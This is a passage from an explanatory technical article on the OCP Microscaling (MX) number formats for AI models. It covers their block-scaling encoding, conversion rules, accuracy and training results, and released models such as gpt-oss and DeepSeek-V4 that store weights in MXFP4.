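# OCP Microscaling (MX) formats: MXFP8, MXFP6, MXFP4 and MXINT8

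## What is an MX format, and how does it store a block of numbers?

Microscaling (MX) formats are short number formats for the arithmetic inside AI models. They store numbers in blocks of 32. Each number takes 4, 6 or 8 bits, and each block shares an 8-bit scale, a power of two that multiplies all 32 numbers. The four formats are MXFP8, MXFP6, MXFP4 and MXINT8, and the digit in each name gives the bits per number. AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm published them as an open standard in September 2023 through the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body that publishes open designs for data-centre hardware.

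MX formats store a model's weights (the values it learned), its activations (the values it computes from an input) and, during training, its gradients (the values used to update the weights). They are usually compared with FP32 and BF16, which are floating-point formats of 32 and 16 bits. Quantization means rounding a model's numbers to a format with fewer bits.

### Why short numbers, and why they need a scale

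The main argument for short formats is that they reduce the amount of data that has to be moved. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) reproduces energy figures for 7-nanometre chips. Multiplying two FP32 numbers takes 1,310 femtojoules and multiplying two BF16 numbers takes 210, but fetching 64 bits from off-chip HBM2 memory takes 350,000. Those 64 bits can hold two FP32 numbers or sixteen 4-bit numbers. Arithmetic on shorter numbers also uses less energy, because the number of logic gates in a multiplier grows with the square of the number of digits it handles.

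Why neural networks tolerate such coarse numbers is less settled. Lemieux and Overton point out that networks mostly perform one simple operation, matrix multiplication, and that each decision depends on many values, so an error in any one of them matters little. This is more an intuition than a proof. Their example is a toy two-layer network that identifies the Fibonacci numbers among the integers 0 to 15, and it classifies all 16 correctly with 4-bit weights.

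A floating-point number has three fields. The sign bit makes it positive or negative. The exponent bits pick a power of two, and the mantissa bits pick a point between that power of two and the next. More exponent bits widen the range from the smallest number to the largest, while more mantissa bits make the steps in between finer. The notation ExMy gives the split: E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, plus a sign bit. If S, E and M are the values in the three fields and m is the number of mantissa bits, the number is

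$$v = (-1)^S \times 2^{E-\text{bias}} \times (1 + M/2^m) \quad \text{when } E > 0,$$

$$v = (-1)^S \times 2^{1-\text{bias}} \times (M/2^m) \quad \text{when } E = 0.$$

The bias is a fixed offset that allows negative exponents. The second line covers zero and the "subnormal" numbers just above it.

E2M1, the 4-bit layout inside MXFP4, has an exponent bias of 1 and represents only eight magnitudes, each with either sign. Exponent field 0 gives 0 and 0.5, field 1 gives 1 and 1.5, field 2 gives 2 and 3, and field 3 gives 4 and 6. Ordinary floating-point formats reserve the highest exponent pattern for infinities and for NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid operation), as *Simulation of Custom-Precision OCP MX Block Floating-Point Formats and Arithmetic* (2026) notes. E2M1 uses that pattern for 4 and 6 instead, which raises its largest magnitude from 3 to 6.

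A format whose largest value is only 12 times its smallest nonzero value can't represent a model's numbers well without scaling. At 8 bits, the standard remedy is to use one scale for a whole tensor (an array of numbers, such as a layer's weight matrix). Software multiplies the tensor by a factor that moves its largest entry to the format's largest value, rounds every entry, and divides the factor out after the matrix multiplication. This mostly works with E4M3 because its largest value is about 229,000 times its smallest nonzero value.

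Using one scale for a whole tensor works badly with E2M1. Once the largest entry is scaled to 6, anything below 0.25, or one twenty-fourth of the largest, rounds to zero. A single outlier among millions of values can therefore turn most of a matrix into zeros. *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (Rouhani, Zhao et al., 2023) gives this limited range as the reason tensor-level scaling fails below 8 bits, and cites earlier work in which scaling small pieces of a tensor separately did better. An MX format gives each block of 32 numbers its own scale, so an outlier can only affect the other 31 numbers in its block.

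### Where the standard came from

In the early 1960s, the numerical analyst James Wilkinson was writing about "block floating point", in which many numbers share an exponent. *MFSA* (2026), a chip-design paper, traces the development of MX from that work through Flexpoint and Microsoft Floating Point. In classical block floating point, the individual numbers are integers with no exponents of their own, whereas in most MX formats each number has a small exponent in addition to the shared one.

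Microsoft did much of the groundwork for the MX standard, which credits two Microsoft papers, one from December 2020 on Microsoft Floating Point and one from June 2023 titled *With Shared Microexponents, A Little Shifting Goes a Long Way*. The 2023 paper's formats, MX4, MX6 and MX9, are easy to confuse with the standard ones, but they share exponents at two levels and aren't part of the standard.

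The 8-bit layouts, E4M3 and E5M2, come from the *OCP 8-bit Floating Point Specification (OFP8)* by Micikevicius, Oberman and colleagues (2023), which OCP approved on 20 June 2023. Its authors worked at NVIDIA, Intel, Arm, Google, AMD and Meta. In the same year, Microsoft and six other companies, not including Google, formed an MX Alliance to standardise 6-bit and 4-bit types as well, according to Microsoft's *Fostering AI infrastructure advancements through standardization*.

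Version 1.0 of the *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, by Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), is dated 7 September 2023. Anyone may use it under an open licence, the Open Web Foundation's Final Specification Agreement, though the specification warns that companies outside the agreement may hold rights of their own. OCP released version 1.1 in October 2026. Kolhe, Demirkiran and colleagues (2026) report in *MXCode* that this version still defines MXFP4 as 32 E2M1 numbers sharing one power-of-two scale.

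### The three parts of a format

Three choices define an MX format: the type of the scale, the type of the elements (the short values stored one per number), and the block size, which is how many elements share a scale. If a block of 32 has scale X and elements P₁ to P₃₂, its i-th number is X × Pᵢ.

In version 1.0, the block size is always 32 and the scale is always E8M0, which has eight exponent bits and no sign or mantissa. The scale is therefore a power of two, from 2⁻¹²⁷ to 2¹²⁷, so a block's values can lie almost anywhere in the range of FP32. A scale of all ones means NaN and makes every value in the block NaN. E8M0 has no zero or infinity, although fprox says in *OCP MX Scaling Formats* that an infinite scale can mark a block as infinite.

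With d bits per element, a block takes 8 + 32d bits, or d + 0.25 bits per number. An MXFP4 block takes 17 bytes, while the same 32 numbers in BF16 would take 64.

| Format | Element layout | Bits per number | Largest element | Smallest nonzero element | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP8 | E5M2 | 8.25 | 57,344 | 2⁻¹⁶ | about 3.8 billion |
| MXFP8 | E4M3 | 8.25 | 448 | 2⁻⁹ | 229,376 |
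| MXFP6 | E3M2 | 6.25 | 28 | 0.0625 | 448 |
| MXFP6 | E2M3 | 6.25 | 7.5 | 0.125 | 60 |
| MXFP4 | E2M1 | 4.25 | 6 | 0.5 | 12 |
| MXINT8 | 8-bit integer × 1/64 | 8.25 | 1 63/64 | 1/64 | 127 |

The shared scale adds a quarter of a bit per number. Halving the block to 16 numbers would let the scale fit them more closely, but would double the overhead to half a bit. NVIDIA's rival 4-bit format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16. It also has a finer block scale (E4M3 instead of a power of two) and a second scale for the whole tensor.

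MXINT8 is the only one of the four formats with integer elements, and the closest to classical block floating point. Each element is an integer from −127 to 127, divided by 64. An implementation may leave the integer −128 unused to keep the range symmetric. The elements have no exponent, so the steps between values are the same size everywhere in the block. MXINT8 takes the same space as the E4M3 variant of MXFP8, but has finer steps for numbers at least a quarter as large as the block's largest and coarser steps for numbers below a sixteenth of it. It therefore suits blocks whose values are all roughly similar in size. Even for the largest values in a block, MXINT8 has one bit less precision than BF16, and fprox observes that a BF16 number whose last mantissa bit is 1 has no exact MXINT8 equivalent.

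### Converting numbers into a block

The specification gives a rule for turning 32 ordinary numbers V₁ to V₃₂ into a block.

1. Take the largest absolute value in the block and round it down to a power of two. Divide that by the largest power of two that the element type can represent. The result is the scale X.
2. Divide every number by X and round it to the nearest element value, with ties going to the value whose last bit is zero. If a number lies beyond the largest element value, clamp it to that value and keep its sign.

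As a formula, the scale is

$$X = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 \max_i |V_i| \rfloor - e_{\max}}$$

where e_max is the exponent of the largest power of two in the element type. For E2M1 that power is 4, so e_max is 2.

For example, an MXFP4 block might contain 15, 6, −0.9 and 0.4, with 15 as its largest value. Rounding 15 down to a power of two gives 8, and dividing 8 by 4, the largest power of two FP4 can store, gives a scale of 2. Dividing the four values by 2 turns them into 7.5, 3, −0.45 and 0.2. The largest value FP4 can store is 6, so 7.5 becomes 6. The 3 is stored exactly, −0.45 rounds to −0.5, and 0.2 rounds to 0. Multiplying the stored values by 2 returns 12, 6, −1 and 0.

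The fall from 15 to 12 comes from clamping. The rule sets the scale using only the power of two at or below the block's largest value, so after division that value can be anywhere from 4 to just under 8, but the largest E2M1 value is 6. A value just under 8 therefore loses almost a quarter of its size. The rounding of −0.9 to −1 and of 0.4 to 0 comes from coarse spacing. E2M1 values near zero are 0.5 apart, and multiplying by the scale of 2 makes that gap 1.

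A larger scale avoids the clamping but puts the representable values further apart. With a scale of 4, the same values return as 16, 6, 0 and 0, so the 15 is nearly right but the −0.9 is rounded to 0. The larger scale gives a lower total squared error for these four numbers (1.97 against 9.17), which is one reason to doubt that the specification's rule is always the best choice. NVIDIA uses a different rule for training. The 15 also reduces the precision available to the other values in the block. If the block's largest value were 6, the scale would be 1 and the 0.4 would return as 0.5 instead of 0.

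The same four values under the same rule come out as follows in each format.

| Format | Scale | 15 | 6 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP8 E5M2 | 1/4096 | 14 | 6 | −0.875 | 0.375 |
| MXFP8 E4M3 | 1/32 | 14 | 6 | −0.875 | 0.40625 |
| MXFP6 E3M2 | 1/2 | 14 | 6 | −0.875 | 0.375 |
| MXFP6 E2M3 | 2 | 15 | 6 | −1 | 0.5 |
| MXFP4 E2M1 | 2 | 12 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| MXINT8 | 8 | 15 | 6 | −0.875 | 0.375 |

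Both 8-bit floating-point variants clamp the 15 to 14, while the 6-bit E2M3 returns it exactly. Whether clamping occurs depends on how close the largest element is to the next power of two, and the number of bits alone doesn't determine it. Clamping can lose at most an eighth of the value for E4M3, E5M2 and E3M2, a sixteenth for E2M3 and less than 1% for MXINT8.

### Multiplying two blocks

Matrix multiplication consists of dot products: multiply two lists of numbers pair by pair and add up the results. For two MX blocks A and B the standard defines the dot product as

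$$C = X^{(A)} X^{(B)} \sum_{i=1}^{32} P_i^{(A)} \times P_i^{(B)}$$

Every number in a block shares the same scale, so in a dot product of two blocks, the two scales factor out of the sum. The 32 multiplications then involve only the short elements, and the chip applies the scales once per pair of blocks instead of once per number. *Cruella* (2026), a design for MX arithmetic on reprogrammable chips, explains that because the scales are powers of two, applying them takes an exponent addition or a shift of the binary digits instead of a multiplication.

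For MXFP4, the sum can be computed in integer arithmetic. *Cruella* uses the fact that every E2M1 value is a multiple of one half, so doubling it gives a small whole number. Each product of two E2M1 values is therefore a multiple of one quarter, with magnitude at most 36, and the sum of 32 products, counted in quarters, fits in a 14-bit integer without rounding.

The block from the example above has scale 2 and elements 6, 3, −0.5 and 0. Suppose a second block has scale 1/4 and elements 1, 2, 4 and 3 in the same places, and all other elements in both blocks are zero. The products of the elements are 6, 6, −2 and 0, which add up to 10, and the scales multiply to 1/2, so the dot product is 5. The original values 15, 6, −0.9 and 0.4 would have given 6.15. Clamping 15 to 12 accounts for 0.75 of the 1.15 difference.

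In practice, lists contain thousands of numbers. Software pads each list with zeros until its length is a multiple of 32. The chip then computes one dot product for each pair of blocks, and the sum of these dot products should be in FP32.

### What the standard leaves open

Version 1.0 of the standard defines what the bits in a block mean but leaves many other decisions to chip designers and programmers. They can store the scale next to its 32 elements or in a separate array. They also choose which 32 numbers of a matrix form a block; fprox lists runs along a row, runs down a column and square tiles as possibilities. In *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*, Rouhani and colleagues say that blocks typically run along the dimension that the multiplication sums over. As a result, transposing a matrix (swapping its rows and columns) puts different numbers together in a block, and these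 need different scales, so converting to MX and then transposing gives a different result from transposing and then converting.

The specification also allows different ways of choosing the scale. An implementation "must" have some mechanism for conversion and "should" support the two-step conversion rule, and the document defines "should" as a recommendation. *Cruella* describes this rule as the required minimum, which is stronger than the specification's wording. Implementations may also round in other ways, as long as rounding to nearest with ties to even is available too.

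The internal precision of the dot product and the order of its additions are up to the implementation. Floating-point sums depend on both, so two compliant chips can return slightly different numbers for the same model.

A product can support any subset of the MX formats. The two variants of MXFP8 count as separate formats, so a chip that handles only E4M3 blocks still complies. The IEEE, the engineering body behind the usual floating-point standard, has a stricter draft for machine-learning formats, P3109, which prescribes a minimum set of operations and the formats they must work on. Lemieux and Overton, both members of the P3109 working group, expect the draft to become a standard in 2027.

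MX can be implemented entirely in software. A chip with native support has circuits that multiply MX blocks directly. A program that rounds numbers to MX values and then multiplies them in FP32 can show how much accuracy a model loses, but it saves no multiplier circuits and can't show how fast native hardware would run. Rouhani and colleagues obtained the accuracy results in *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* this way, with a library that emulated the formats on existing graphics processors.

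## How accurate are models that run in MX formats, and which released models use them?

Accuracy depends mainly on the number of bits and on whether the developer trained the model for the format. Converting a finished model to an 8-bit MX format usually reduces its accuracy only slightly, but converting it to MXFP4 can reduce accuracy severely. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI all trained their MXFP4 models to tolerate the rounding before releasing them.

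### The 2023 benchmarks

The first accuracy results came from companies behind the standard. Rouhani and colleagues ran more than two dozen benchmarks, including translation, image classification, speech recognition and language modelling. In every benchmark, emulation software rounded both inputs to each matrix multiplication to MX values.

Trained FP32 models were prepared for inference (running a finished model) in three ways. Direct casting converts the model to an MX format without further adjustment. Calibration, a kind of post-training quantization, runs a small dataset through the model once and chooses the rounding so that errors partly cancel. Fine-tuning trains the model for a few more passes over its data with MX rounding applied, so that the weights adapt to it.

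The table gives some of the direct-casting results. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. ResNet-50 and MobileNet v2 are image classifiers, and their columns show the percentage of images they label correctly.

| Format | LLaMA-7B, wikitext perplexity | ResNet-50 | MobileNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 9.488 | 77.40 | 72.14 |
| MXINT8 | 9.504 | 77.27 | 71.61 |
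| MXFP8 E4M3 | 9.768 | 75.94 | 65.74 |
| MXFP8 E5M2 | – | 73.78 | 53.50 |
| MXFP6 E2M3 | 9.628 | 76.42 | 67.76 |
| MXFP6 E3M2 | – | 73.75 | 53.46 |
| MXFP4 | 27.201 | 42.39 | 0.25 |

MXINT8 lost almost no accuracy. It matched FP32 to within the standard deviation on every language task, for both LLaMA-7B and the much larger GPT-3 175B. MXFP4 nearly tripled LLaMA-7B's perplexity and left MobileNet v2 little better than guessing among 1,000 labels. Its effect varied a lot between models, though, and a large translation model's BLEU score fell only from 27.63 to 26.33.

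Calibration raised ResNet-50's accuracy in MXFP4 to 69.99%, and fine-tuning raised it to 74.86%. For MobileNet v2, the figures were 18.88% and 65.41% respectively. Fine-tuning didn't always beat calibration. The speech recogniser Wav2Vec 2.0 got 18.90% of words wrong in FP32 and 42.62% after direct casting to MXFP4. Calibration cut that to 24.39%, while fine-tuning cut it only to 29.64%. Rouhani and colleagues didn't fine-tune the two language models because of their size, so these experiments don't show how much accuracy fine-tuning could recover in a large language model.

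### Why MXFP6 often beat MXFP8

MXFP6 often did better than MXFP8 despite having two fewer bits per number. Rouhani and colleagues observe that variants with more mantissa bits generally did better, but that can't explain this result, because E2M3 (MXFP6) and E4M3 (MXFP8) both have three mantissa bits.

The likely cause is clamping, although this is an inference from the formats and the scores. The standard's conversion rule scales each block so that its largest value lies between one and two times the element type's top power of two. The largest E4M3 value is only 1.75 times that power, because the next code is reserved for NaN, while the largest E2M3 value is 1.875 times. If the blocks' largest values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 19% of blocks have a value above the limit in E4M3 and about 9% in E2M3.

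The other two variants, E5M2 and E3M2, provide a rough check. Both have two mantissa bits and a maximum of 1.75 times their largest power of two, so they clamp equally and differ only in range. Their scores on ResNet-50 and MobileNet v2 are within 0.04 points of each other. MXFP8's wider range seems not to have helped these classifiers, while E4M3's lower relative maximum seems to have hurt them somewhat. If so, a better rule for choosing the scale would remove most of MXFP6's advantage.

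### Why MXFP4 loses the most

In an MXFP4 block, one outlier sets the scale for all 32 numbers, and E2M1 has too little range to represent the other 31 alongside it. Language models routinely produce such outliers. Their feed-forward layers, which process each place in a text separately, end with a matrix called the "down-projection", whose inputs are especially uneven. *Diagnosing FP4 inference* (Cim, Kandemir and Topcu, 2026) measured these inputs in Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Averaged over the layers, the largest input was 310, while 99.9% of inputs were below 4.3.

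Suppose an MXFP4 block contains the value 310 and 31 ordinary inputs. The conversion rule gives a scale of 64, so everything below 16 rounds to zero, including all 31 ordinary inputs. The outlier divided by 64 is 4.84, which rounds to 4 and converts back to 256, an error of 17%. The scale must be a power of two, so it can't be adjusted slightly to fit the outlier better.

This second error seems to matter more than the lost small values. *Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) finds that MXFP4's error rises sharply with the size of the value. *M2XFP* (2026) isolates this error by keeping only the largest value of each block in 16 bits and the rest in MXFP4, which brought the perplexity of several language models almost level with NVFP4's.

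Quantizing activations reduces accuracy more than quantizing weights. In the 2023 experiments, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 11.147 with MXFP4 weights and MXFP6 activations. Putting the activations in MXFP4 as well raised it to 27.201.

### What NVFP4 does differently

NVFP4 uses the same E2M1 elements as MXFP4 but scales them at two levels. Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026), in *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, give the calculation. First, software computes one scale γ for the whole tensor X. Each block of 16 numbers then gets its own scale Δ, which it stores in E4M3:

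$$\gamma = \frac{\max |X|}{6 \times 448}, \qquad \Delta = \text{round}_{\text{E4M3}}\left(\frac{\max_{i \le 16} |x_i|}{6\gamma}\right)$$

Here 6 and 448 are the largest E2M1 and E4M3 values. A stored element P decodes to γ × Δ × P. The tensor scale γ brings the block scales into the range of E4M3, which is much narrower than that of E8M0. NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per number, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4.

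With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the block containing 310 would get a scale of 52, the nearest E4M3 value to 310/6. The outlier would become 312, an error of less than 1%. Values below 13 would still round to zero, but the outlier would share its scale with only 15 other values instead of 31.

In *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4*, Chhugani, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of the smaller block and the finer scale separately, using tensors from two 8-billion-parameter models. Halving the block size reduced the share of activations that round to zero from 20% to 13% and cut the squared error by about a fifth (1 decibel). The finer scale cut the squared error by half or more (3 to 4 decibels).

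They then measured the effect on whole models by directly casting both weights and activations in all linear layers. The first two columns of the table below show averages over six benchmarks, and the third shows MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Format | Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 70.53 | 73.47 | 83.19 |
| MXFP4 | 61.25 | 65.50 | 72.52 |
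| MXFP4, modified | 66.50 | 70.84 | 82.06 |
| NVFP4 | 67.02 | 71.48 | 82.69 |

Standard MXFP4 trails NVFP4 by about 6 points on the two small models and 10 on DeepSeek-R1. An average or a single test can hide large losses. DeepSeek-R1's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, barely changed (95.98 to 95.91), while Llama's fell from 83.18 to 65.37.

### Closing the gap

The modified MXFP4 in the table combines three changes by Chhugani and colleagues. First, they halved the block to 16 numbers. Second, if the block's largest value would land between 3 and 3.5 after scaling, they halve the scale so that the value lands between 6 and 7 and is rounded or clamped to 6. The relative error on that value stays the same (3.3 becomes 3, 6.6 becomes 6), and the small values in the block get twice the resolution. Third, they give each run of 128 numbers an additional 8-bit factor between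 1 and 2, which adjusts the outliers more finely than a power of two can.

The result is within 0.7 points of NVFP4 on all three models and runs on existing chips. But it uses blocks of 16, so it isn't standard MXFP4, which uses blocks of 32. Chhugani and colleagues got the smaller blocks on NVIDIA hardware by running the NVFP4 circuits with scales restricted to powers of two.

Frumkin and colleagues, at AMD, kept the standard block and asked how much software could recover. They tested six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and combined several techniques:

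- GPTQ, a post-training method, rounds a weight matrix one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error so far.
- A Hadamard rotation mixes the activations before rounding. It multiplies the activations X and the weights W by a matrix R with RRᵀ = I, so that (XR)(WR)ᵀ = XWᵀ and the exact product doesn't change. An isolated value of 32 in a group of 32 becomes 32 values of about 5.7, which suit a shared scale much better.
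- Midmax, their own rule, doubles the scale whenever the block's largest value would otherwise land at 7 or above. It switches at the same point as the scale rule from Chhugani and colleagues.

The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over five common-sense benchmarks with 4-bit weights and activations, unless noted otherwise.

| Change | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
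| GPTQ instead of plain rounding | +1.32 | +0.78 |
| Rotation in groups of 32 | +1.17 | −0.45 |
| Midmax, without rotation | +0.25 | – |
| Adding a scale for the whole tensor | −0.66 | built in |
| 6-bit activations (MXFP6) | +1.74 | – |

GPTQ, rotation and Midmax together raise MXFP4 accuracy by about 3 points. Adding a tensor scale, which NVFP4 needs, made MXFP4 worse on average. That makes sense if the accuracy loss comes from a poor fit between each block's scale and its largest value, because a single factor for the whole tensor shifts every block by the same ratio, which helps some blocks and harms others.

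Sources disagree about whether rotation helps. *Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* reports that standard rotations, which work well with 4-bit integers, reduce MXFP4's accuracy. Frumkin and colleagues found an average gain at every rotation size, although rotating the full width of the activations helped less than rotating groups of 16 or 32. Both results favour rotating small groups. A full-width rotation probably spreads outliers into blocks that had none.

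On the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the best MXFP4 recipe scored 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 82.7% for NVFP4 and 85.4% for BF16. MXFP4 weights with MXFP6 activations scored 85.7%. On the common-sense benchmarks, MXFP4 had the highest peak score on two of the six models and NVFP4 on the other four. These are the best results from a large sweep of recipes, so they somewhat overstate the accuracy of both formats. The choice of recipe changed the scores about as much as the choice of format did, so comparing the formats with a single recipe can mislead.

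Another option is to leave the most sensitive layers in higher precision. Cim and colleagues simulated 4-bit rounding in all seven kinds of weight matrix in Qwen2.5 models, then restored one kind at a time to 16 bits. In the 7-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 7.31 with all seven in MXFP4 and 6.47 with all seven in NVFP4. Restoring the down-projections lowered the MXFP4 figure to 6.81, and restoring the up-projections, which open the feed-forward layer, lowered it to 6.99. Restoring the attention layers' query matrices lowered it only to 7.23. Outliers explain part of this pattern, but the up-projections were also sensitive even though their inputs are much less extreme. The feed-forward matrices are also bigger than the attention matrices, so restoring them removes more of the rounding.

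### gpt-oss, the first prominent MXFP4 model

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which divide the weights in each feed-forward layer into many groups, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The larger model has 128 experts per layer and uses four per token.

In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, only the expert weights are in MXFP4, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The other weights are in BF16, and NVIDIA expects the activations to be in BF16 too, according to its *GPT OSS 20B Overview*. OpenAI applied the MXFP4 rounding during post-training, the stage in which a model learns to reason and use tools, so the weights could adapt to it.

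The memory saving is easy to work out. The 120b model has 116.83 billion parameters, which would take 234 GB at 16 bits each. Its feed-forward layers hold 114.71 billion of them, nearly all expert weights. At 4.25 bits each, those take

$$114.71 \times 10^9 \times 4.25 / 8 \approx 60.9 \text{ GB}$$

and the other 2.12 billion take 4.2 GB at 16 bits. The total is 65.2 GB, or 60.7 GiB, almost exactly the 60.8 GiB that OpenAI lists. This fits on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory and leaves some space for the text in progress. MXFP6 experts would have brought the total to about 94 GB, so among the MX formats only MXFP4 makes a single 80 GB card possible. The 20b model shrinks from 42 GB to about 14 GB and runs in 16 GB.

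According to the model card for *gpt-oss-20b*, OpenAI ran all its evaluations with the MXFP4 weights. The 90.0% that gpt-oss-120b scored on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, is therefore the score of the model people download. There is no 16-bit score to compare it with, so it's hard to tell how much rounding reduced accuracy.

Almost all of gpt-oss's memory is in the experts that OpenAI quantized, so quantizing anything else would have saved little. But experts are feed-forward layers, the kind that tolerated 4-bit rounding worst in the findings on layer sensitivity. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) argues that developers of 4-bit models protect accuracy by training with the rounding and by restricting it to weights with few outliers. The extreme values in feed-forward layers occur in the activations, which gpt-oss leaves at 16 bits.

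### DeepSeek and Kimi

"FP4" on a model's label can mean MXFP4, NVFP4 or something else, so each release needs checking. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4 in 2026 in two sizes, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report, lists MXFP4 as the format for the expert weights and for part of the "indexer", a component that selects which earlier parts of a long text the model attends to. Most other weights are in FP8 with one scale per 128 × 128 block of numbers, which differs from MXFP8's one scale for every 32 numbers.

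DeepSeek added the rounding during post-training, through quantization-aware training. The training software keeps an FP32 master copy of the weights, rounds it to MXFP4, and then converts the result to FP8 for the multiplications. The conversion to FP8 loses no information. Each 128 × 128 square contains 512 MXFP4 blocks with different scales, but E4M3 has two more exponent bits than E2M1, and these can represent the differences as long as the scales aren't too far apart. DeepSeek checked that its weights meet this condition. Gradients go straight to the master copy, as though the rounding hadn't happened. During reinforcement learning, the model generates text with the actual MXFP4 weights, so it behaves as it will after release.

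Weights trained for one 4-bit format don't necessarily suit another. Red Hat AI converted V4-Flash to NVFP4, and its model card, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-NVFP4-FP8*, reports noticeably lower accuracy. It attributes the loss to differences between the formats and to DeepSeek's weights already being in 4 bits. NVFP4's advantage in direct casting therefore doesn't carry over to a model trained for MXFP4.

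DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash followed in September 2026 and mixes more formats. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model in the open-source software vLLM, lists the expert weights as MXFP4 and nearly everything else as MXFP8. *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026) confirms the MXFP4 experts but describes the attention weights only as FP8. The guide's count of 23.6 billion scales suggests that the MXFP8 label fits the model's lookup tables but not its attention weights. At one scale per 32 numbers, as in MXFP4 and MXFP8, the 557.2 billion expert weights would need 17.4 billion scales and the 196.6 billion lookup-table entries would need 6.1 billion. That leaves almost no scales for the attention weights, so each of their scales must cover far more than 32 numbers.

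The whole checkpoint takes about 511 GB. The experts account for roughly 296 GB of that, scales included, where BF16 would need 1,114 GB.

V4.1-Flash also keeps its key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token, in 4 bits. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a copy of DeepSeek's model card, describes the main cache as E2M1 numbers with one E4M3 scale for every 16. NVFP4 uses those elements, block size and block scale, so the main cache isn't MXFP4. It takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's figure. A million tokens therefore take less than 1 GB. vLLM's recommended settings for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips store the indexer's separate cache in MXFP4.

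Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 goes further than the others by using MX formats for activations as well as weights. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, specifies MXFP4 weights and MXFP8 activations, with quantization-aware training. Moonshot announced the model in July 2026 and has since published the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking also had 4-bit expert weights in groups of 32, but they were integers, and the MX standard has no 4-bit integer format. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 5.6 TB at 16 bits each and about 1.5 TB at 4.25 bits, or more if some weights stay in a wider format.

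## Can a language model be trained in MX formats?

MXFP8 training has matched BF16 closely, including in one run of 15 trillion tokens. MXFP4 training also works, but the model needs more data to reach the same loss, and researchers disagree about which corrections keep it stable. Most of the MXFP4 evidence comes from short runs.

OpenAI and DeepSeek introduced MXFP4 only in post-training, so that the finished weights would tolerate rounding. Training in an MX format is more ambitious because it runs the training multiplications in that format, including those involving gradients, to make training faster.

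### Three multiplications per layer

A linear layer multiplies its input activations X by its weights W. Training it takes three matrix multiplications:

$$Y = XW^T \quad \text{(forward)}$$

$$dX = dY\,W \quad \text{(activation gradient)}$$

$$dW = dY^T X \quad \text{(weight gradient)}$$

Here dY is the gradient of the loss (the model's prediction error) with respect to the layer's output. Backpropagation passes the activation gradient to the previous layer, and the optimiser uses the weight gradient to update W.

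As in DeepSeek's post-training, the optimiser usually updates an FP32 master copy of the weights, which software then rounds for the multiplications. Without the master copy, most updates would be lost to rounding. For example, if two neighbouring MXFP4 values are 0.0156 and 0.0234 and a weight is at the lower one, an update of 0.0004 leaves it far below the midpoint, so it rounds back to 0.0156. In the FP32 copy the updates add up, and after about ten such updates the weight rounds to 0.0234.

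Transposing a matrix changes which numbers share an MX block, which also complicates training. X has one row per token and one column per input. The forward multiplication sums over inputs, so each block must hold 32 numbers from a row of X. The weight gradient sums over tokens, so each block must hold 32 numbers from a column. W and dY have the same problem, because each also appears in two multiplications that sum over different dimensions.

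One solution is to quantize every matrix twice and keep both copies, which takes extra time and memory. The two copies of W also have different rounding errors, so the backward pass computes gradients for a slightly different function than the forward pass used. The alternative is to give each 32 × 32 square of numbers a single scale, which stays valid when the matrix is transposed. A chip can still treat the square as 32 standard MX blocks with equal scales. But one outlier now sets the scale for 1,023 other numbers instead of 31.

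### MXFP6 and MXFP8

In 2023, Rouhani and colleagues trained GPT-style models with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters from scratch in emulated MX formats, using settings tuned for FP32. At 1.5 billion parameters, the loss was 2.74 in FP32, 2.75 in MXFP6, and 2.76 with MXFP4 weights and MXFP6 activations and gradients. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so increasing the loss by 0.01 increases perplexity by about 1%. For the smallest model, the loss was 0.03 higher than FP32 in MXFP6 and 0.06 higher with the MXFP4 and MXFP6 mix. All of these models were small even for 2023, as GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than the largest of them.

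NVIDIA tested MXFP8 on a far larger scale. In *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8*, Mishra, Stosic and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Throughout training, its perplexity on held-out text stayed within 0.5% of a BF16 run's, and its benchmark scores matched the BF16 run's. They also trained a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 1 trillion tokens, whose final loss was within 0.1% of BF16's. The 8-billion-parameter run simulated MXFP8 on 3,072 Hopper graphics processors, so it provides no evidence about MXFP8's speed.

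The recipe uses E4M3 for every tensor, whereas earlier FP8 training used the wider-ranging E5M2 for gradients. With a separate scale for every 32 numbers, E4M3 has enough range, and its extra mantissa bit is more useful than E5M2's wider range. An 843-million-parameter model trained equally well with either format for gradients, but an 8-billion-parameter model was substantially worse with E5M2 gradients.

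The recipe also rounds the scale up, where the specification's rule in effect rounds it down:

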